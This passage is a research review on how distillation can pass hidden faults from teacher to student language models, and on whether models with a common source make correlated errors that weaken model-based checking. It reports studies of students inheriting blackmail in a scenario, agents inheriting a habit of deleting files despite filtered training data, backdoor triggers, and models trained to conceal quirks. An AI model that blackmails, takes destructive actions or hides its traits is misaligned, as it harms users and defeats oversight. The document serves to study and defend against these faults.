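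Blackmail did not always transfer from teacher to student. After learning from Gemma 4, the same Qwen base model blackmailed in at most 1 per cent of runs, even though it engaged with the scenario. Llama 3.2 3B reached at most 3 per cent, probably because it was too small to follow the scenario. Nemotron, the student that did learn to blackmail, had 120 billion parameters and had already been fully trained as an assistant. Nobody has explained why it was more susceptible than Qwen, so developers can't yet predict which faults a given student will pick up.

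### DeepSeek's censorship and a finance model

CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies how models work internally, got a more reassuring result. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by the company's founder, cgorlla, describes how the team used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The team then tested both models on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere. One pair, for example, covered the famines of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine.

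Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with a sample of human ratings. On the main political questions, DeepSeek had a 45-point gap between its scores for the Chinese subjects and for their counterparts. Distillation changed each student's gap by at most one point. In an example from Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows*, DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student described evidence of "internment-type facilities".

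Critics objected that finance answers contain no censorship to learn. cgorlla replied that companies mostly distil for narrow tasks, and that the test was meant to find out whether unrelated behaviour is passed on too. The question is reasonable, but the test covered only one teacher and one kind of task. Semafor adds that it did not establish why the censorship was not passed on. CTGT has some interest in the result, since it builds models for financial firms that worry about Chinese models, although it says the models it sells don't use Chinese ones.

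This result doesn't contradict the finding that Llama learned denials from Qwen. CTGT trained its student on a few hundred finance examples, while Llama was trained on 20,000 answers on all sorts of subjects. CTGT's student was also a finished assistant with settled answers to political questions, whereas Llama 3.2 3B was a base model that had not yet learned to behave like an assistant. The amount of data probably matters too. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* found that students pick up hidden traits more precisely as the number of examples grows. An American company that borrows a Chinese model's skill at one task therefore seems to run little risk of importing its politics, but the risk is larger for a developer who uses such a model to turn a base model into a general assistant.

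### Agents that learned to delete

Bad habits in agents can do immediate damage. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the teacher, to delete files and accounts. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 harmless jobs, such as listing directories and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "wipe" or "purge", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

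The agent was tested on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete things or do something reversible, like archiving them. A control student learned from a teacher trained on reversible actions instead of deletion.

| Test | Llama before training | Control student | Student of the deleting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan: first action was destructive | 1.2% | 6.9% | 35.5% |
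| Several steps: first action was destructive | 3.2% | 4.9% | 24.9% |
| Several steps: something was destroyed by the end | 6.4% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

The one-plan figure overstates the effect of the teacher's habit. A student whose teacher had practised random harmless tasks also reached 16.4 per cent in the one-plan test, apparently because it had learned to act at once instead of investigating first. When agents could investigate before acting, that student stayed close to the original model, but the deleting teacher's student did not. Repeated runs varied a great deal, however, with the three runs of the one-plan test giving 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent.

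Dang and colleagues next had a language model check the remaining plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one plan out of 1,200, and the students deleted things no less often afterwards. The deleting teacher's remaining plans even looked slightly more cautious than the control teacher's.

The filter itself might have passed on some information about the teacher's habit. In one run it discarded 84 per cent of the teacher's plans and left none for many prompts, so the set of remaining prompts could reflect the habit even though each remaining plan was harmless. The researchers did not confirm this, and the habit also transferred in larger models where the filter kept most of the data.

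In most of these tests the teacher and student came from the same family, often from the same base model. When a Qwen model learned from the Llama teacher, its rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent on average, but in one of three runs it fell to 3.6 per cent. This is only weak evidence that a student picks up the habit from a teacher in another family. When a prompt explicitly forbade destruction, nearly all the students obeyed at least 97 per cent of the time, so a company that uses a distilled agent can protect itself somewhat by stating what the agent must not delete.

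### Broad habits and rare triggers

A teacher's broad habits seem to pass to students more easily than rules that apply only in rare circumstances. Mansurov and colleagues found that students trained on a teacher's written answers hardly ever learned its rule to refuse prompts containing certain words. But when they trained teachers on science exam questions and distilled them using unrelated material, the students did learn something.

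The clearest case was a small Qwen model, which scored 50 per cent on a school science exam before distillation. It scored 57 per cent after learning from the exam-trained teacher's everyday answers, and 56 per cent after learning only from that teacher's number sequences. With a teacher that had no exam training, the same methods gave 49 and 47 per cent. Most of these experiments ran only once. The Gemma students barely improved on this exam, perhaps because the larger one already scored 89 per cent.

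Mansurov and colleagues think that training a model for a test changes its output slightly almost everywhere, so any sample contains some trace of it. A rule about trigger words doesn't affect the output until those words appear. Dang and colleagues got a similar result with a teacher that became destructive after a trigger phrase. Its students inherited none of this behaviour. But that teacher had learned its rule less firmly than the one that always preferred deletion, which might also explain why the behaviour wasn't passed on.

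This suggests that a hidden backdoor in a closed model would usually not carry over when another developer trains a model on its written answers. It's less reassuring about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, because a fault that rarely appears can have a cause that is present throughout the teacher's writing. Gemini's blackmail, for example, appeared in an unusual situation, but the Google DeepMind team thinks it came from a general inclination to play roles.

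Whether a fault transfers can also depend on how strong it is. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, steered two teachers towards complying with harmful requests, then distilled them using only harmless data. With Llama 2 as the teacher, the behaviour began to transfer abruptly once the steering passed a certain strength. If other faults behave like this, a teacher might be unsafe to copy even if a slightly better version is safe.

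Faults do not seem to grow as models learn from one another. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models, each on text from the previous one. When they used supervised fine-tuning, the original trait mostly faded or stayed the same. A chain is more varied than this when a Chinese model learns from Claude and an American model then learns from the Chinese one, but the result gives some reason to expect a fault to weaken along the way.

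### When deletion works

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven habits that a small Olmo 3 model showed after fine-tuning, including using bold type, leaning liberal and telling people that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, using a language model as judge and several more technical methods. They then deleted the top tenth or quarter and trained the model again.

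For most habits, deleting the most relevant training examples worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the most relevant tenth of the data did not make the model use the phrase less. Training on coding problems alone was enough to bring out the liberal lean. Rosser and Lee suspect that many of these habits belong to an assistant character the model learned late in base training, and that almost any fine-tuning brings this character out. If so, a developer may be wrong to blame the latest teacher for them.

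Refusal was the main exception. Deleting the examples that taught it made the model refuse less, and training on code alone did not make the model refuse more. Adding refusal examples back to the coding data restored refusals. This makes it harder to keep a teacher's good habits without its faults, because refusals are easier to lose than the other habits.

Deletion also works well when a fault comes from a separate batch of bad data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to general questions 18.7 per cent of the time. A language model flagged 97 per cent of the reckless examples, and removing them cut the rate to zero. Deleting half the data at random only cut it to 13.9 per cent. This method would help a developer who had bought a contaminated dataset, but it helps less with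 a frontier teacher, whose faults may be spread across everything it writes.

### What the developer has to know

Replacing answers has worked better than deleting them, but the developer has to know that the fault exists, which prompts influence it, and which other teacher lacks it. The right prompts are fairly obvious for political censorship. The link between blackmail and role play was not obvious, and the Google DeepMind team found it by guessing at several subsets and retraining the model for each. The new answers also bring in habits from the second teacher, which need their own tests.

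Some researchers have tried to suppress faults during training instead. The method in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* limits how far the student's activations can move in the direction of a trait, and it preserved performance on the intended task. To use it, a developer must already know the trait well enough to find its direction.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that does not require this. It collects several datasets from one teacher and compares how each would change the base model's weights. The changes that teach a task differ from one dataset to another, while a hidden trait should pull in the same direction every time. The estimated direction of the trait is

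$$\tilde{u} = S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes disagree. A developer can exaggerate the model's movement in this direction until it starts to mention the trait in unrelated conversations, then decide whether to remove it. This looks like the most useful tool for faults that nobody has named. But the method targets subliminal learning, and it may not work on faults that pass between different base models. It also finds whatever is consistent in a teacher's influence, which could include the caution that the developer wanted to keep.

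It may be hard to remove one trait cleanly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found that related ones tend to transfer together, at least between copies of the same model. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that when researchers block one feature of the output that carries a trait, another feature tends to carry it instead. In one test, blocking cut the transfer to about a quarter of its former size.

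A student can also help reveal its teacher's faults. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers distilled models that had hidden quirks and a tendency to conceal them. The students often described the quirk when questioned, perhaps because they learned about it faster than they learned to hide it. One teacher became more cheerful as a conversation went on, and its student described this in detail, although the training data contained only single exchanges. The effect seems to depend mostly on subliminal learning, so the method would be more useful to a developer whose teacher is an open model from the same family as the student than to one whose teacher is Claude.

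Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student in ambiguous situations instead of relying on data inspection. A small team can run some of these tests, and they would have caught the habit of deleting files. But someone has to think of a situation before anyone can test it. Anthropic had full access to its own records and still did not find one of Claude's January intrusions until August. A developer who copied Claude that spring could not have known which answers to replace.

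## Whether models with a common source fail together

Two models can agree on most questions because both usually answer correctly. To find out whether they fail together, researchers have to compare the models' mistakes and estimate how many would coincide by chance.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and model B gets 50 wrong. The table shows one way their answers could overlap. The numbers in brackets are what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated.

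| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 880 (855) | 20 (45) |
| A wrong | 70 (95) | 30 (5) |

The models are both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of the questions. That sounds like a lot, but unrelated models with these error rates would match on 86 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) applies to right and wrong answers in this way, expresses the excess as a share of the distance to perfect agreement:

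$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.91 - 0.86}{1 - 0.86} \approx 0.36$$

Someone who uses B to check A's work cares most about the 30 questions that both get wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, relate the share of such questions to the two error rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation $\rho$ between the models' mistakes:

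$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.38. Two models with these error rates could share anywhere from 0 to 50 mistakes, so accuracy scores alone are a poor guide to how well one model would check the other.

Kappa counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ, which is a weakness when questions have several wrong answers (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*). Tieman and Markou (2026) therefore separate two quantities in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. The first is how often both models are wrong when at least one is, which is 25 per cent in the example and would be 3 per cent by chance. The second is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Studies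 of "correlated errors" differ in which of these they measure.

### The same wrong answers

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often models give the same wrong answer. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions.

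| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |

Nearly every pair of models exceeded the rate for random guessing. The team then used regression to find which features of a pair predicted a higher rate. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. The rate was about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and high accuracy in both models added 13.5. The team left architecture out of the Helm analysis because many of those models are closed.

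Better models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. But Kim and colleagues didn't examine whether models had a common teacher, so their study can't show how much distillation contributes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. This suggests that public information about a model's origins can be incomplete.

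The team also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About a fifth of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job. When firms competed to fill a fixed number of posts, they hired the best people by using the newest models, whose accuracy made up for their similarity to one another.

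### Choosing a checker from another family

A company that wants one model to check another might pick the checker from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with 15 open models from five families. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect whether it treats a statement as true. They counted how often two models both treated the same false statement as true.

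With one type of probe, the correlation between mistakes was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With another type of probe, it was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent. A checker from another family is often less accurate, or not different enough to make up for its own mistakes. A small developer is probably better off looking for accuracy first.

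Adding more models doesn't fully solve the problem either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 recent frontier models all failed on the same questions, which made up about 3 per cent of each of two test sets. That is far more than the correlations between pairs of models would have predicted, and the gap remained when the group had only one model per company. The estimate is rough, because it rests on 16 questions in one set and six in the other. Even so, the rate is far higher than for the ten independent models, which almost never all fail together.

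Tieman and Markou offer a more promising way to choose models. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose writing had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, although the link was modest. When they used this measure to pick groups of five models, majority votes gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by other equally capable groups. A buyer could use this method without knowing the models' origins. However, similar writing isn't always a sign of similar thinking. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that entries to programming contests became more alike in wording after ChatGPT's release, but not in approach.

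### Resemblance to a presumed teacher

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure distillation directly in two ways. They had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also used adversarial prompts to get models to misstate who had made them. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17 for resemblance and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, compared with 3.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.63 for Llama 3.1 70B. The team concluded that most well-known models were highly distilled, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions.

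The results don't support such a firm conclusion. DeepSeek has released small models that it openly trained on R1's answers, and on mathematics problems these scored only 3.2 to 3.8 for resemblance to R1. On the same problems, Claude scored 4.1 for resemblance to GPT-4o, although the team considers Claude one of the least distilled models. The scores aren't strictly comparable because they use different reference models, but a good test of distillation should not score models known to be distilled lower than one presumed not to be.

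The identity test has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as designed for distillation from GPT, yet it mostly named Microsoft as its maker, apparently because its developers had prepared data about its identity. Base models made more identity mistakes than the finished assistants built on them, which the team interprets as a sign of more distillation. But the team acknowledges that such mistakes can also come from web text or invention, and later training may simply teach a model the right name.

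Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, showed that simple resemblance can be a very unreliable way to identify a model's teacher. They distilled small models from known teachers, then tried to identify each one's teacher from four candidates. When they compared the meaning of the models' answers, they identified the teacher every time if it was Llama 3.3 70B, but never if it was gpt-oss-120b.

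Their own method compares the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it calculates

$$f = \ell_R(x, y) - \ell_S(x, y)$$

where $\ell_S$ is the student's average loss per token on that answer and $\ell_R$ is the earlier version's. A high value means that later training made the student much better at predicting that teacher's text. This identified the right teacher for all 19 students, and also for seven publicly released models that had learned from R1. In a test with one small student, 32 training examples were enough.

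The method needs the teacher's written-out reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, accuracy on the released models fell to zero. So the method would be of little use for testing whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude unless investigators had Claude's full reasoning. It also assumes a single teacher, but the researchers describe the ancestry of modern models as "deeply entangled". They found signs that QwQ-32B, one of Olmo 3's teachers, had learned from R1, though they call this preliminary.

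### Narrower than people's preferences

Models can also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, such as a request for travel advice, each person chose among four answers. Three expressed different values, and the fourth was a default answer from Llama.

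The researchers placed people and 21 models on two scales, one from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. People in every country were spread widely across both. In English, all the models leaned towards reason and autonomy, and their answers covered the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. A grieving person who wants religious comfort, for instance, would usually get a secular reply.

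Preference tuning relies on people choosing between answers, so when all the answers reflect the same values, it is hard to train a model for people with other preferences. Researchers tried four standard training methods on PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 models, and all four had trouble learning either traditional or security-minded preferences.

Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely. They did this by asking one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of prompts with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent on average. Data from one model prompted this way worked much better than independent answers from 21 models. They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

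This suggests that copying several frontier models would add less variety than a developer might expect. It could work better to ask one frontier model for deliberately different answers and let the open model's intended users choose among them. This would help with questions of value but not with questions of fact, where most of the different answers would be wrong.

### How the baseline changes the result

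The studies of shared mistakes compare models with an imaginary set of independent ones, so researchers have to decide what independence would look like. Question difficulty affects this comparison because even unrelated models tend to get hard questions wrong together. If two such models each miss 10 per cent of easy questions and 50 per cent of hard ones, and half the questions are hard, each misses 30 per cent overall. Multiplying those rates gives 9 per cent of questions that both get wrong, but the true figure is 13 per cent if their errors are independent within each difficulty level.

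Jo and colleagues allowed for this with a model from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, $a_i$ is how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ converts the total to a probability. This is how they found that difficulty explains much of the excess agreement on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Some of the correlations even became slightly negative.

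But a question might seem hard only because every model has the same gap in its training data. When the team analysed OpenAI's models on their own, the correlation between them disappeared, although they presumably have a lot in common, because the method treated whatever they all got wrong as difficult. The correlation reappeared as the team added other companies' models. The team also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

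On HELM, the models may have been independent, or they may all have been so similar that the method could not detect it. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters even after the analysis allowed for difficulty, and these clusters matched the models' families and developers better than their skills. Some of the similarity on Hugging Face seems to come from a common origin.

If a company uses a second model to check the first, an error that the second model misses is a problem whether the cause is a hard question or a common teacher. The cause matters when choosing a fix, because switching to a model with a different teacher won't help if the question is what made both models fail.

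### Do people pick up the models' mistakes?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, to forecast 568 events from the prediction site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models are about equally accurate, averaging forecasts with errors this similar is only slightly more accurate than using one. Shared errors would do more harm if people adopted them.

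The choice of baseline matters here too. If all three models give an event a 60 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, all three have the same error, even if 60 per cent was a sensible forecast. Some of the correlation between the models' errors therefore comes from luck.

Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they were also moving towards the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled and forecast much more accurately than any of the three models, so less experienced people might defer to a model more.

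Before ChatGPT was released, people overestimated the chances of events in much the same subjects as the models later did, especially technology. This suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, but the comparison covers only five subjects.

### Four causes of likeness

Two models may make the same mistakes because one learned from the other or both learned from a third. They may also have been trained on web text containing the same errors, or their developers may have trained them for similar goals, with similar tests and raters. As models get more answers right, the questions they still get wrong are increasingly the same hard ones. Kim and colleagues add that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may give those more often.

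Web text alone can have a large effect. When researchers trained Olmo 3's base model on answers written by people, it still called itself GPT almost half the time. The 21 models' similar values could come from goals or text. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned less towards reason and autonomy, and some shifted the other way in Hindi, so the text available in each language probably has some influence. The causes also overlap, since web text includes frontier models' output.

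To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers have to train the same student on different teachers' answers. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) did this with two small Qwen models and three teachers. Each student learned only from correct solutions, yet how well it recovered when its reasoning went off course followed the same pattern as its teacher's. This is good evidence that distillation can pass on a weakness, though in reasoning rather than safety. Tang and Yen used the same method to study harm avoidance, but they compared how often students avoided harm overall, which doesn't show whether two students of one teacher fail in the same scenarios.

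One study comes close to measuring shared safety failures. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained student models only on the answers that three open models from other families gave to harmless prompts. After this training, the students' safety failures predicted their teachers' failures better than before. The study didn't test whether two students of the same teacher fail together, which matters most for a field with many open models.

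### An experiment that would settle more

The missing experiment would start with three base models from different developers. Olmo 3's base model could be one of them, because its training text is public. Researchers would train copies of each base model on the same prompts, with each copy learning from answers by one of three teacher models or by people. They would keep only prompts that every source had answered acceptably, as Tang and Yen did, and train each combination of base model and answer source three times, producing 36 students.

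The researchers would then give every student model the same safety tests: harmful requests, harmless questions on sensitive subjects, offers of a reward for lying, and decisions that put someone at risk. They would record each result separately instead of only an average score.

The main comparison would be between pairs of students with different base models. Some pairs would have the same teacher and others would have different ones. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two students' failures, the effect of a common teacher is

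$$\rho_{\text{same teacher}} - \rho_{\text{different teachers}}$$

Both kinds of pair face the same scenarios, so hard scenarios affect them about equally, and the researchers don't have to estimate difficulty first. Students of a teacher that makes many mistakes would fail together more often simply because they fail more, and using correlations instead of raw counts helps correct for this. The students trained on human answers would show how much similarity was already present in the base models.

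If two students each failed 5 per cent of 2,000 scenarios, they would both fail on about five if their failures were independent, and on about 34 if the correlation were 0.3. That difference is large enough to detect. Training small models at about $30 a run would cost roughly $1,000 in total, and testing would probably cost much more. Using open teachers such as gpt-oss would avoid the legal restrictions on copying closed models, though a frontier laboratory could also run the experiment with its own models.

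The researchers could also have the student models check one another's work. If students missed more errors by models that shared their teacher than errors by other models, a company would have a reason to choose a checker with a different teacher. If they didn't, and the two correlations were about equal, copying one popular teacher would threaten variety less than critics of monoculture fear.
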